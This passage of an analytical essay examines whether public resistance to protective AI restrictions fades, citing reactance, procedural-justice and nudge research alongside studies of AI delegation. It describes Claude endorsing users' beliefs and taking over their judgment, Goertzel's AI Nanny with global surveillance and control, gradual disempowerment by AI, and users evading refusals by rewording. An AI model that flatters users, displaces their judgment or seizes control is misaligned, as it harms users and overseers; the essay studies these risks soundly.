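Edinburgh's residents clearly rejected a proposed congestion charge in a vote, according to *Stockholm votes 'yes' to congestion charging* by T&E, a group that campaigns for cleaner transport. They might have come to accept the charge, as Stockholm's residents did, but nobody can know. Other policies face opposition after they are adopted. Opponents of Germany's 2023 heating law attacked it as a ban, and Mother Jones (2026) reported in January that the next government was trying to roll it back. In 1974 the US Congress ended a requirement for seat belt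 interlocks, which stopped a car from starting until the people in front had buckled up. *Reactions to policy action*, a 2025 paper on climate policy, warns that backlash can threaten both the adoption and the survival of coercive policies.

This problem affects Stockholm too. If opinion had not improved during the trial, residents would probably have voted the charge out, and Stockholm would now be an example of lasting resistance. Its surveys show that opinion can change a great deal, but they don't show how often it does.

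The experiments by Granulo and colleagues avoid this problem because participants were randomly assigned to read about either a planned policy or an existing one. Their weakness is that nobody lived under the policies. British participants who read that the government had banned commuting by car could still drive to work. They might also have reasoned that a ban that had lasted a year must be workable. Laurin used India to rule out this kind of inference.

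This does not necessarily mean that the experiments exaggerate how much resistance fades. Support in Stockholm doubled between 2005 and 2011, a much larger change than the 16% in the experiments. Perhaps this is because people who only imagine a rule never discover that they can manage under it. *Expectations and changing attitudes of bar workers* reports that Scottish bar workers, who experienced a smoking ban first-hand, were fairly positive about it beforehand and became more so. This was true of both smokers and non-smokers, although all of them also gained cleaner air at work. The evidence on British walking and cycling schemes is more mixed. *Scoping review of public attitudes to government active travel interventions* reports that some schemes gained support after they began, but not equally across social groups, and that there are limited data from after the start.

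People may accept restrictions more readily when the restrictions protect them. The economist Samuel Bowles told Mother Jones that people accepted seat belt and smoking rules partly because few disputed the benefits to their own health, and because their families already wanted them to buckle up. A customer's family would probably welcome a block on a fraudulent transfer for a similar reason.

### Why an AI's restrictions may never feel settled

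Researchers do not yet seem to have followed people's reactions to an AI's restrictions long enough to see whether resistance fades, so any answer is an inference. People seem likely to come round to an AI's restrictions less readily than they came round to Stockholm's charge.

One reason resistance to AI restrictions may not fade is that companies keep changing them. Each new model may refuse things the last one allowed, or the reverse, so users have little reason to treat any limit as permanent. Companies also sometimes back down, as OpenAI did in August 2025 when it restored GPT-4o within days of removing it. A user who remembers that may conclude that complaining works. Even Sweden's well-established congestion charges lost a little support after the authorities revised them, according to *Long‑Term Effects of the Swedish Congestion Charges*.

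Users can also switch to a competitor, much as the participants in Brehm's experiment could buy the record elsewhere. They may not need to switch, since rewording the request sometimes gets a different answer. If even a small chance of avoiding a ban provokes reactance, restrictions like these should keep provoking it. Resistance should fade more under a law that made every bank delay suspicious transfers than under one bank's policy, because customers couldn't avoid the delay by changing banks.

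Resistance may also persist when an AI judges each case separately. A speed limit changes once, and drivers then adapt to it. A payment assistant that blocks a transfer in March and another in June imposes a new loss each time, and Granulo's experiments suggest that people think most about their losses when a change is still ahead of them. Customers might get used to the assistant in general and still be angry at each block. The benefits may also remain unclear, because a customer whose transfer was blocked may never find out whether the recipient was a fraudster.

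If people do come to accept a restriction, a company should be careful about treating this as proof that it was right to impose it. Eliasson asks whether it is ethical to impose a policy against people's wishes because they will approve of it later, and worries that this reasoning could justify all sorts of paternalism. Stockholm residents came to support the congestion charge even when they thought it had no effect, so people might also come to support a protective AI that does not protect them.

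Falling complaints can also mislead a company because the users who minded a restriction most may have left. Suppose 30 of an assistant's 100 users resent a new restriction, and 20 of those 30 switch to a competitor. A survey a year later would find that only 10 of the remaining 80 resent it. Resentment would seem to have fallen from 30% to 12.5%, even though nobody had changed their mind.

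## The view that people resist illegitimate authority, not restriction

Stockholm's residents may have accepted the congestion charge partly because they had voted on it, which gave it legitimacy. Legitimacy is the belief that an authority has the right to decide and that people should obey it. Supporters of the third view think legitimacy matters more than how much a restriction takes away, so they expect people to resist even a nudge from an authority that lacks legitimacy.

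If this view is right, a customer who is angry about a blocked transfer may mind how it was blocked more than the loss of the option. The payment assistant may never have asked why they were sending the money, or they may think its maker has no right to judge. A company could fix the first problem and keep the restriction, so this view is convenient for anyone who wants to build a protective AI.

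### Fair procedures and the duty to obey

Much of the evidence comes from research by the psychologist Tom Tyler and others on why people obey the police and the courts. According to the theory of procedural justice, people judge an authority by how it makes decisions and treats them, not only by whether they get what they want. Tyler writes in *Mechanisms of Legal Effect* that an authority decides fairly when it lets people put their case and is neutral between them, and treats them fairly when it shows respect and has motives they can trust.

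In an experiment reported in *'I can see that it's bad for them'*, about 300 people rated the police after learning how officers had treated someone else. They gave higher ratings for trust (3.70 against 3.01) and legitimacy (3.28 against 2.80) when the treatment was fair. These differences are fairly large, at roughly 0.7 and 0.5 standard deviations. But the participants were only observers, and a person who has just lost something may care less about how politely it happened.

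*Reforming the police through procedural justice training* (Weisburd, Telep and colleagues, 2022) describes a randomised trial with working police officers in several cities. Intensive training made officers more respectful in high-crime areas. Residents perceived less police harassment and violence, and crime fell. But the trained officers also made fewer arrests, so residents may have been responding partly to less restriction.

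Some parts of fairness may matter more than others. *How do the courts create popular legitimacy?* reports that the legitimacy of courts depends most on whether people think judges are trustworthy and concerned about them, and less on whether people can give their side and judges are neutral. An AI could easily hear everyone's explanation and apply the same rule to all, but it might struggle to persuade people that it cares. This ranking is uncertain, since *Using lessons from criminal justice research to improve conservation law enforcement* notes that critics say studies of policing measure procedural justice inconsistently.

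People may also obey an authority they consider illegitimate because they fear the consequences of disobeying. Tyler (2015) contrasts policing that relies on surveillance and penalties with policing that relies on willing deference. Researchers can try to separate the two motives in surveys. *Social distancing in America*, a study of COVID-19 rules, separately measured "normative" and "non-normative" obligation, roughly the feeling that one ought to obey and the feeling that one has to.

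A hard restriction such as a speed limiter holds the car to its limit whatever the driver thinks of the judge. The driver's motive for obeying should matter more for behavior the limiter doesn't control. A driver who feels no duty to obey is presumably more likely to tamper with the limiter, or to speed in a car without one. *Rebuilding trust between police communities through procedural justice reconciliation* (2020) reports that legitimacy is the most powerful influence on several kinds of voluntary cooperation, such as reporting crimes and testifying in court.

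### Which restrictions the public approves of

The police mostly protect people from each other, so research on policing reveals little about paternalism. Surveys about health and safety policies are more relevant. *A World-Wide Consensus on Nudging?* (Sunstein, Reisch and Rauber, 2017) surveyed about 1,000 people in each of eight countries on whether they approved of 15 hypothetical policies, most of them nudges. Majorities approved of most of the policies in nearly every country.

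Approval depended on more than how much freedom each policy left. Majorities in most of the countries rejected a carbon charge on plane tickets and a charitable donation on tax returns, although people could have opted out of both. Yet majorities in every country except Japan approved of one meat-free day a week in public canteens, which takes an option away. People seem to dislike policies that take their money without asking. They may also have thought a meat-free day unimportant, since they could eat elsewhere.

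A larger body of evidence does show a preference for lighter measures. *Public acceptability of government intervention to change health-related behaviours* (Diepeveen, Ling and colleagues, 2013) reviewed 200 studies on smoking, alcohol, diet and exercise. Of the 105 studies that measured support for specific policies, 99 found a majority in favour of some form of intervention. Support was generally higher for less intrusive policies, such as warning labels and education campaigns, than for taxes. Of the 21 studies that covered policies on alcohol prices, 17 found little support for them. But smoking bans in workplaces and indoor public places were popular, even though they are much more restrictive than a price rise.

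Some Americans even prefer more restrictive policies. In *When do people accept government paternalism?*, Treger (2023) found in a national sample that the public's preference for nudges has been overstated. Treger explains in *The public wants the government to protect them from themselves* that respondents preferred taxes and bans to nudges for improving nutrition and reducing smoking, but preferred nudges for retirement savings. They had no preference for safety at pools and on electric bicycles, and they rejected coercion over moral matters such as pornography and euthanasia. Treger suggests that people who know they lack the willpower to give something up may welcome obstacles.

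If so, customers might want a payment assistant they cannot override, at least for mistakes they expect to regret. But, as with speed limiters, some of the approval may be for limits on other people. Diepeveen and colleagues found the most support among people who did not do what the policy targeted. A customer who never sends money to strangers might likewise support a block on such transfers.

People also support protecting children more than protecting adults. In the same review, people supported restrictions on selling alcohol and tobacco to minors more than penalties for adults who use these products, and 14 of 19 studies on diet, or on diet and exercise, showed strong support for action in schools. An AI company could probably win broad approval for restricting what children can do, but it would learn little from this about how adults would react to the same restriction.

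The COVID-19 pandemic is a partial exception, because many adults accepted severe limits on their own lives. Those limits also protected other people, and the threat was unusually clear. Banerjee, Savani and Shreedhar (2021), in *Public support for 'soft' versus 'hard' public policies*, note that earlier research suggested people supported softer measures. An update, *Do the public support 'hard' or 'soft' public policies?* (2024), reports that support for hard policies appears to have fallen steadily since mid-2020. People may therefore let an authority use unusual powers in an emergency without accepting that it can keep them.

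### How much trust explains

If legitimacy drives acceptance, people who trust their institutions should approve of more restrictions. Sunstein, Reisch and Kaiser (2019) tested this in *Trusting Nudges?*, using the same 15 policies in Belgium, Denmark, Germany, South Korea and the United States. They added up people's trust in ten institutions, such as the police, the courts and parliament, to give a score from 10 to 70. For one policy, which encouraged electricity companies to enrol customers in green energy by default, predicted approval rose from about 55% at the lowest score to almost 95% at the highest.

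Across all 15 policies, each additional point of trust was associated with about 0.33 percentage points more approval, or around 20 percentage points from one end of the trust scale to the other. Everything the researchers measured, including country and politics, explained only about 17% of the differences in people's approval.

Their estimates also allow a more direct test of the third view. If people resist only illegitimate authority, those who trust institutions most should hardly care how intrusive a policy is, so trust should raise approval most for the most intrusive policies. Going from the lowest to the highest trust raises approval by about 23 points for required information, 18 for defaults, and 16 for the two most intrusive policies, which removed sweets from checkouts and meat from public canteens one day a week. The differences between these increases could be due to chance,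 but trust clearly did not help the intrusive policies more. It seems to make people more favourable to policies of every kind, though they still prefer the milder ones.

Comparisons between countries only partly fit the trust explanation. Sunstein and colleagues sorted the countries in the earlier eight-country survey and its European predecessors into three groups. Most Western democracies approved of policies that had a legitimate purpose and suited most people's interests. Japan, Denmark and Hungary were less enthusiastic, while China and South Korea approved of nearly everything. Distrust of government could explain Hungary's results, but Danes generally trust their government and still approved less. South Koreans approved more even though they had little confidence in their government and, during the survey, were holding mass protests against their president, whom critics accused of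 corruption.

Survey answers from China are hard to interpret for a different reason. Respondents may trust the government, like its policies, or feel unable to criticise either, even anonymously. An AI company could misread its customers in the same way if they feared losing their accounts for criticising a restriction.

### When legitimacy is really agreement

A person's view of an authority may also depend on whether they like what it does. *Moral Agreement With Punished Acts Decreases Perceptions of Punisher Legitimacy* reports an experiment with about 500 people that varied both how fairly the police behaved (procedural justice) and whether participants morally agreed with the act the police punished.

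| Condition | Average legitimacy of the police |
|---|---|
| Fair procedure | 4.29 |
| Unfair procedure | 3.57 |
| Participants disagreed with the punished act | 4.50 |
| Participants agreed with the punished act | 3.36 |

Agreement affected people's ratings more than fairness did. Neither effect appeared to depend on the other, so they can be added together. People who saw nothing wrong with the act would then rate a fair police department at about 3.7, while people who condemned the act would rate an unfair department at about 4.1. A customer who is sure their transfer is harmless resembles the first group. A polite explanation and a chance to object might improve their opinion of the payment assistant, but probably not to the level of someone who thought the block was right.

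The aim of a policy affects reactance as well as approval. In *Message framing to inform cancer prevention pricing interventions*, Lee, Cristello and colleagues (2021) showed 1,850 adults in Britain and the United States messages about raising the price of tobacco, alcohol, or sugary food and drink. Policies on tobacco aroused the least reactance, and policies on sugary products the most. It made no difference whether the message proposed a tax, an end to discounts, or an end to cheap versions. Messages about protecting children improved only some outcomes. People apparently cared more about what the government wanted them to give up than about how it would raise the price.

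Party loyalty can distort judgment even when people try to set it aside. In *On the misplaced politics of behavioural policy interventions*, Tannenbaum, Fox and Rogers (2017) call this partisan nudge bias. They described five nudges to 462 Americans and illustrated each with a randomly chosen liberal or conservative use. One nudge, telling people what others do, could encourage poor families to claim food assistance or rich ones to claim tax breaks. They asked participants to ignore the example and judge the method in general.

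Liberal participants rated a method more favorably when its example was liberal, and conservative participants did so when its example was conservative. The expected bias was 0.62 standard deviations among people who called themselves very liberal and 0.26 among those who called themselves very conservative. Two smaller studies found the same pattern among senior officials and city mayors, though the result for the 48 mayors was not statistically significant.

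In another study, 355 people read about a law that encouraged employers to enrol workers in retirement savings plans automatically. Both the Bush and Obama administrations had enforced the law, but some participants read only about Bush and others only about Obama. Liberals approved of automatic enrolment more when they read about Obama, and conservatives more when they read about Bush, though the result only just reached significance. Participants seem to have judged the method by how they felt about the president. Procedural justice doesn't easily explain this, because both administrations had the same right to enforce the law and neither description mentioned unfair treatment.

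The bias disappeared when Tannenbaum and colleagues left out the examples and the presidents. People with libertarian views still liked nudges less, so some people objected on principle. But when participants had an example, their opinion of its aim predicted their attitude to nudges about three times as strongly as libertarianism did. Treger found a similar effect for coercive policies. Democrats and Republicans showed similar support when their own party proposed a policy, and much less when the rival party proposed it.

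Political feelings about an AI company or its owner could therefore affect how people judge its restrictions. Two assistants might block the same transfers and provoke different reactions because their makers have different reputations. Treger's respondents also became more supportive of a policy when they learned that even 55–65% of the public backed it. This suggests that telling people a restriction has majority support could make it more popular, although that wouldn't make the restriction fairer.

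### Objecting to a policy while sharing its aim

Some people share an authority's aim and still object to what it does, so agreement with the aim cannot be the whole explanation. Arad and Rubinstein (2018) studied this in *The People's Perspective on Libertarian-Paternalistic Policies*, using online experiments with students at universities in Germany, Israel and the United States. One concerned a savings plan that would put 8% of a person's salary into an account with attractive interest. Some students could choose whether to join, while others imagined that the government had made employers enrol them and that they could opt out. Another concerned background music in workplace cafeterias that would steer people away from unhealthy food without their realising it.

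| Students who... | Germany | Israel | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| would join the savings plan on their own | 74% | 79% | 78% |
| would stay in if the government enrolled them | 42–55% | 68–70% | 60–65% |
| disliked the government's automatic enrolment | 53% | 28% | 42% |
| disliked the music when the government required it | 35% | 45% | 31% |
| disliked the music when the employer chose it | 25% | 18% | 14% |

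Fewer students accepted the savings plan when the government was behind it. Some apparently turned down a plan they would otherwise have chosen, which would be reactance to a mere default. Even among students who said they would join on their own, 59% in Germany, 26% in Israel and 42% in the United States disliked the government's automatic enrolment.

The aim was even less controversial in the cafeteria experiment, where no more than 4% of students in any country disagreed that people should eat less unhealthy food. Many still disliked the music, and between 55% and 67% preferred green labels on healthy food even if the labels would work less well. They worried mainly about manipulation and about a slippery slope, in which the government might go on to steer people where there was no agreement about the right choice. About half of the students who did not oppose the music also worried about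 manipulation, so people can tolerate a policy without being comfortable with it.

The students were making hypothetical choices. With a real savings plan, many who said they would leave might never get round to it. Approval can be just as poor a guide to behaviour. Reisch and Sunstein warn in *Do Europeans like nudges?*, their survey of six European countries, that respondents cannot be expected to think carefully about a policy's consequences. Someone may approve of fraud blocks in general and still resist the first one that stops a payment they want to make.

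A comparison in the cafeteria experiment seems to favour the third view. Fewer students objected when an employer chose the music than when the government required it, although the method and aim were the same. The difference could be due to chance in Germany but was clear in Israel and the United States, so at least some people care who is intervening.

People seem to care who restricts them, but not for the reason the third view gives. Students in Germany and Israel were more likely to say that diet was none of an employer's business than that it was none of the government's. Students in Israel therefore thought the employer had less right to intervene, yet they minded its intervention much less. Perhaps they minded the government's more because it has more power. An employer can influence only its own staff, who can eat elsewhere or change jobs, while a government can extend a policy to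 everyone. If the same is true of AI, people might tolerate a restriction from a small company that they think has no right to impose it, but object to the same restriction once that company's assistant is hard to avoid.

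## The view that people will give up their options too readily

People who hold the fourth view worry that customers may not object to a company's assistant that is hard to avoid, because they like what it does for them. A customer might first let the payment assistant flag suspicious transfers, then let it pay the bills, and after a few years stop looking at the account. The assistant would then be making nearly all the decisions, even though nobody had taken anything from the customer.

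### Why people might hand over control

The simplest reason is that people often keep a default that doesn't suit them because changing it takes effort. Sunstein (2024), in *Brave New World?*, gives the example of employers who enrol workers in a savings plan automatically. Some workers who are worse off in the plan never leave, perhaps out of inertia, and those who benefit might have joined anyway. Similarly, if an AI assistant came with permission to spend $500 without asking, many households would probably leave that permission in place without ever thinking about it.

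People may also stop checking a system that usually works, and this can be sensible. If the payment assistant makes one mistake in every 1,000 payments and checking a payment takes a minute, the customer would spend almost 17 hours, on average, to find one mistake. But a customer who has stopped checking won't notice if an update makes the assistant produce ten times as many mistakes.

*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) reports an experiment in which people could let an AI make decisions in grammar tasks, travel tasks, and questions about images. Participants who believed more strongly that the AI would be right were much more likely to let it decide, while knowing more about AI made no reliable difference. New evidence about the AI moved their beliefs in the right direction, but on one measure only about half as far as probability theory prescribes.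 People who revise their beliefs this slowly might keep trusting an assistant for some time after it got worse, but they would also be slow to start trusting it. It is also reasonable to hand more decisions to an AI that is more often right, so the experiment links trust to delegation but does not show that people delegate too much.

People can also give up control gradually without noticing how much they have given up. Brendan McCord argues in the Cosmos Institute's *Brave New Nudge* (2026) that letting an AI choose your car does little harm, but that someone who defers to it on every important decision for ten years will lose the ability to judge for themselves. Each time the AI chooses better than they would have, it makes more sense to defer again, and they get less practice at deciding.

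McCord cites a 2025 study by Bastani and colleagues, in which high-school students using ChatGPT scored 48% higher on practice work and then 17% lower in exams without it. People may also misjudge how much an AI helps them. Becker and colleagues found that experienced programmers worked 19% more slowly with the AI tools of the time but believed they were faster. Both studies concern skill at particular tasks, so they give only limited support to McCord's larger claim about judgment.

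### Gradual disempowerment

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) apply a similar worry to whole societies. They argue that humanity could permanently lose its influence without any AI seizing power, because companies, governments and individuals would keep replacing people with machines that do the same things better or more cheaply.

The argument starts with why economies, states and cultures serve people as well as they do. People steer these systems deliberately, for example by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. The systems also depend on people's labour and thinking, and would collapse if they failed to support people's basic needs. In the United States, labour income is about 60% of GDP, and consumer spending is around 70%. If AI did most of the work, households would have less to spend unless governments redistributed the profits. A government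 funded by taxes on AI companies would also have less reason to listen to its citizens.

Competition would push everyone to hand decisions over to AI. A firm that insisted on human approval for its decisions would lose business to a faster firm that did not. Companies that grew rich from AI could then spend money to influence politics and public opinion, which would make it harder for people to use either to protect their position. Incomes might rise for years in the meantime, so people could easily fail to notice that they were losing influence. In the most extreme version, AI systems outbid people for land and energy, and people struggle to meet their basic needs.

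Most of this argument does not depend on people willingly giving up control. A manager might hate handing decisions to an AI and do it anyway to keep the firm in business. Gradual disempowerment could therefore happen even if people resented every step. Kulveit and colleagues give a reason to think resistance might fail, which is different from evidence that people would not resist.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that accounts like this one assume AI will keep progressing without interruption. Public resistance could interrupt that progress. However, Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to give states unprecedented influence over culture and behaviour, which might make it harder for people to organise. Research on individual users can't settle this prediction because it is about politics.

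### What people ask Claude to decide

The best evidence on individual users comes from *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study of 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, from one week in December 2025. To protect users' privacy, the researchers had AI models read the conversations and rate how far each one could distort the user's beliefs, replace the user's value judgments, or lead the user to act against their own values. They call this risk "disempowerment potential" because a transcript rarely shows what the user did next.

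They also looked at a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. The table compares those ratings with the average for all rated conversations. Its rates of severe cases come from Anthropic's summary of the research.

| What the conversation could distort | Severe cases | Ratings where the risk was moderate or severe | Ratings where there were signs of actual distortion |
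|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | 1 in 1,300 | Above average | Above average |
| Value judgments | 1 in 2,100 | Above average | Below average |
| Actions | 1 in 6,000 | Above average | Below average |

Users mostly asked for this kind of help. Some repeatedly had Claude write messages to a romantic interest and sent them with few or no changes. Anthropic describes such users as "voluntarily ceding" their agency. The risk was moderate or severe in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with less than 1% of those about software development.

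Severe cases seem rare per conversation, but one person can have many conversations. If every conversation carried the same risk of severely distorting the user's beliefs, someone who had 300 conversations a year would have about a one in five chance of at least one severe distortion. The risk is probably concentrated among fewer people, but the study could not follow users across conversations. The rates are also rough. The AI's ratings were within one level of a human's over 95% of the time, but the scale had only four levels, and a few mistakes can greatly change a rate as low as 1 in 6,000.

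The high ratings are the strongest support here for the fourth view, since they suggest that people like conversations in which they give up some of their judgment. But the users who leave ratings may be unusual, and nobody knows how they would have rated a more cautious answer. The low ratings in the last column are less informative because the researchers often identified those cases by the user's expressions of regret, and someone who told Claude that a message it had drafted "wasn't me" was unlikely to give it a thumbs up.

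People may also have liked these conversations because Claude agreed with them. When a conversation risked distorting a user's beliefs, the most common cause was that Claude endorsed what the user already thought. A protective AI would often have to disagree with people, for example by telling a customer that the person they are sending money to is a fraudster. The ratings are therefore weak evidence about whether people would welcome protection they had not asked for.

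They do suggest a risk for companies that train their models on users' approval. Sharma and colleagues tested this with an automated judge of the kind that companies use in training, on 360 artificial prompts designed to tempt a model into taking over the user's judgment. Choosing the answers that the judge scored highest did not much change how often the model did this. Among the conversations that users rated, moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, but the researchers could not tell whether changes in the models, the users, or who chose to leave ratings explained the increase.

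### The case for accepting some protection

Some writers think people should accept limits on what they can do. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel made an extreme proposal of this kind in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011). He imagines an AI somewhat more intelligent than people, with worldwide surveillance and control of a huge number of robots. It would stop people from developing dangerous technology, including vastly more intelligent AI, until they had worked out how to do so safely.

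Goertzel includes several safeguards. The AI Nanny would have to give up control within 200 years. It would have strong inhibitions against changing its own goals, against rapidly changing its own intelligence, and against doing anything that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew about it in advance. It would also have to stay open to the suggestion that it had misunderstood its goals. Goertzel adds that an open, international and democratic project would make the developers less likely to secretly keep control for themselves.

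These safeguards would do little for individuals. The AI Nanny could take an option away from 40% of people if the other 60% did not mind, and it would apparently decide for itself what a majority would oppose. At the end of the 200 years, it would hand control to a more intelligent AI, not back to people. Goertzel also admits that if someone found a fatal flaw soon after launch, nobody could undo the mistake. LessWrong's *Nanny AI* cites Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon's objection that making such an AI safe would require solving most of the problems it is supposed to give people time to solve.

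Goertzel dislikes the idea too, calling it odious, but thinks it may be necessary in the way that government is. He also tells readers who dislike it that they may enjoy it once it arrives. Similar reasoning about Stockholm's congestion charge worried Eliasson.

Sunstein, who also worked on the international surveys about nudges, proposes something much milder: a choice engine, which recommends an option based on people's answers about their situation and preferences. These engines can be more or less paternalistic. One for retirement savings might only suggest a plan, or it might show people several warnings before letting them pick one with high fees. A highly paternalistic engine might forbid every plan except the one it rated best, which would be a hard restriction.

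Sunstein generally wants to leave people free to choose, but writes that this freedom is "only a presumption". He thinks a mandate or ban can be justified when people neglect their own future so badly that it would make them much better off. Policies that treat everyone alike often affect the wrong people. Graphic warnings on sugary drinks, for instance, can influence people who have no trouble with self-control more than people who do, and the average person in a large sample would have paid about $1 to avoid seeing them. An AI choice engine could help by leaving people alone when they did not need help. This might annoy fewer people, but those it singled out might mind more, as the experiments on control aversion suggest.

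Sunstein's safeguards are mainly legal. Lawmakers would update consumer protection for AI, restrict hidden fees, and possibly keep companies from offering options that are clearly worse than an available alternative. These rules are partly meant to prevent companies from designing choice engines that exploit people's biases instead of correcting them.

In *Liberal AI* (2026), Sunstein argues that choice engines can preserve autonomy and respect dignity. In a reply for the Cosmos Institute, McCord contends that the freedom to ignore a recommendation protects only people who still want to use that freedom and can judge well enough to do so. But people can lose some skills without losing control of their lives. Sharma and colleagues give the example of people who can no longer navigate by the stars because they have GPS. On their account, losing a skill disempowers someone only if they needed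 it to see the world accurately or to act on their own values. By this standard, forgetting how to compare car loans might be harmless, while forgetting how to work out what one wants from a career would not be.

### Giving a choice away and having it taken

The evidence that people rely on AI does not contradict the evidence for reactance. A customer who lets the payment assistant handle every bill probably believes they could take the job back, so on Brehm's theory they have lost no freedom to react against. If the assistant then refused to let them make a payment, they would lose a freedom, and they could strongly resent the assistant even while relying on it heavily.

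What people say they want from AI agents fits this distinction. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) asked adult AI users about 45 everyday tasks that agents could carry out for them. People who trusted the agent more, or had already used AI for the task, wanted more automation. But when participants answered in their own words, they often wanted the AI to do much of the work while they stayed involved, supervised it, or kept the final say. The arithmetic of checking payments suggests they might not use that final say very often, but they could still be angry to lose it.

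Some of the most dependent users in the Claude study consulted Claude before almost everything they did, down to whether to shower or eat first. They were distressed by caps on how many messages they could send. These caps limited their access to the AI but not their other choices, so their distress may be closer to fear of losing support than to reactance. Still, it shows that people can depend on an AI without accepting whatever its maker imposes.

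Anyone who holds the strong version of the fourth view also has to explain why most participants in the experiment by Bartling and colleagues would give up a decision only in return for better prospects. Perhaps keeping control took them little effort. A person with forty bills to pay has more reason to hand over the decisions.

Voluntary delegation could still weaken resistance later. Someone who has let an AI choose their investments for ten years may no longer feel able to choose them. Under Brehm's theory, people feel reactance only over choices they believe they can make, so taking the option away at that point might provoke very little reactance. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning people to delegate many or few decisions to an assistant for several months, then removing their power to overrule it. If McCord is right about what delegation does to people, those who delegated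 many decisions should object less.

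## Whether it matters that a machine imposes the restriction

Most of the evidence on the four views concerns restrictions imposed by people, such as judges, governments or other players in an experiment. It applies to a protective AI only if people respond to a machine roughly as they would to a person who did the same thing. They might resist a machine less, because most of the agents in Kosfeld and Falk's game who gave less under a minimum saw the minimum as a sign of distrust, and people may not feel distrusted by a machine. But a customer who can explain an unusual payment to a bank clerk may doubt that a payment assistant would understand, and so might resist the assistant more.

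### The same minimum from a person or an algorithm

The closest test of the same restriction comes from Dorner and Fellner-Röhling (2025), in *Performance consequences of automated workplace control*. They paired people online as worker and principal. The worker had 90 seconds to move up to 50 sliders to their exact midpoints, and both players earned money for each success. In some rounds the worker faced a minimum of 4, 13 or 26 sliders, depending on the group, and earned nothing for falling short. In half of the experiment the principal decided whether to impose the minimum. In the other half an algorithm decided on the principal's behalf. (It chose at random, but the workers did not know that.)

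Among the 244 workers, those who faced a minimum did about equally well whether a principal or the algorithm had imposed it. Unlike in Kosfeld and Falk's game, the minimum did not reduce effort. Over five rounds, workers did better when a principal imposed a minimum than when a principal left them free, but it made no difference whether the algorithm imposed one. Taken on its own, the first round showed no effects.

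Workers' feelings did depend on whether a person or an algorithm was in control. On a scale from 0 to 100, they rated control by the algorithm as more benevolent than control by a person (58.0 against 51.3). The gap was wider (71.2 against 54.8) when the minimum was only 4 sliders, which almost anyone could manage. Workers also said that a person's minimum made them less motivated, but that an algorithm's did not. Dorner and Fellner-Röhling had not planned these comparisons, so the results are only suggestive, but they fit the idea that people take control more personally when a person imposes it.

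The minimum was meant to raise the principal's income, not to protect the worker. It was also enforced by a penalty, so a worker could still ignore it and lose the pay. In a later game, workers who had been controlled were less likely to trust the principal with any money, and it made no clear difference whether a person or the algorithm had controlled them. Using a machine to impose a restriction may make it seem less unkind, but may not protect the reputation of the company behind it.

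In *Give Me a Choice* (2024), an AI actually took choices away from participants. They made more accurate decisions without a choice, because the AI was highly accurate at the task. But those who had a choice felt more autonomous and found the task more meaningful, and these differences grew over time. This growth is some evidence against the view that resistance fades, although a person can feel less autonomous without resisting. The study doesn't show whether a human supervisor who removed the same choices would have had the same effect.

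### Counting sliders and judging people

Studies of monitoring seem to contradict each other. In *Algorithmic versus human surveillance leads to lower perceptions of autonomy*, Schlund and Zitek (2024) found across four experiments that people reacted worse to monitoring by AI than by a person. In two of the experiments, students thought up ideas for a theme park over Zoom. Partway through, either a research assistant or an account called "AI Technology Feed" told them they weren't producing enough. Students who thought an AI was watching criticised the monitoring more and performed worse. In the other two, people recalled being monitored or imagined working in a call centre, and those who thought about AI monitoring felt less autonomous and were more inclined to resist.

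*Humans judge, algorithms nudge* (Raveendhran and Fast, 2021) found the opposite in five experiments. People accepted tracking of their behaviour more readily when only technology was involved, because they worried less that someone would think badly of them.

The two sets of results may fit together if people's reactions depend on how the machine uses the information. Schlund and Zitek argue that people expect an algorithm to ignore context and misread them. That is a small problem if the algorithm only gives feedback, like a smartwatch that fails to count a bike ride, but a serious one if an insurer uses its data to set premiums. When they described AI monitoring in the call centre as a way to help workers develop, people lost less of their sense of autonomy and resisted less.

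This could also explain why workers in the slider experiment were fairly relaxed about the algorithm. There was little for a machine to get wrong in checking whether a slider was at its midpoint, whereas rating an idea for a theme park takes judgment. If this explanation is right, people should mind a machine less than a person when it applies a fixed rule, as a speed limiter does, and more when it has to interpret their behaviour, as a payment assistant does. However, the experiments differ in many other ways, and nobody in the monitoring studies lost an option.

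### Governments that hand decisions to AI

The worry about being misjudged grows when nobody can correct the machine. Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, approach this through principal-agent theory, which studies what happens when someone hands a task to an agent they cannot fully supervise. They treat the public as the ultimate principal and identify three problems with AI as the agent:

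- Assessability: whether anyone can understand how the AI reaches its decisions. A customer might ask why the payment assistant blocked one transfer and allowed another like it.
- Dependency: whether it is still possible to take the task back. A bank that had dismissed its fraud investigators might be unable to manage without the assistant.
- Contestability: whether people can challenge a decision and get it changed.

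Wuttke and colleagues predict "failure by success", in which an efficient AI wins support at first, governments use it more widely, and the public then notices these problems and turns against it. In Stockholm, by contrast, opposition was strongest just before the congestion charge began.

A preregistered experiment with 1,198 people in the UK tested part of this. Each participant read three descriptions of how a government might work, one each about tax returns, welfare applications and the risk assessments used in bail decisions. For each topic, the experiment randomly assigned participants to read about human officials, an AI with only its benefits, or an AI with the same benefits and one of the three problems. After each description, participants rated their trust in government and how far they felt that control was slipping away.

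| Description | Trust in government | Perceived loss of control, from 1 to 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Human officials | 3.21 | 4.14 |
| AI with benefits only | 3.71 | about 4.5 |
| AI with benefits and dependency | Lower than with human officials | 5.43 |
| AI with benefits and poor contestability | Lower than with human officials | 5.36 |
| AI with benefits and poor assessability | Lower than with human officials | 5.43 |

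The second row may be the most useful for thinking about a protective AI. People who read about a fast, cheap and accurate system trusted the government more but felt they had less control. A company that measured only its customers' trust could miss that they felt less in control.

In the most striking result, 81.6% of participants who read about an AI that the government could no longer do without felt a lack of control, compared with 45.4% of those who read about human officials. Feeling a lack of control here means scoring above the middle of the scale. This gap doesn't just reflect the difference between a person and a machine, because the texts also described different problems. The tax text about dependency on AI described a government that had laid off many of its auditors, remaining staff who could not find the cause of systematic errors, and experts who were warning of a dangerous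 reliance on AI. The text about human officials mentioned delays and occasional mistakes but contained no such warning.

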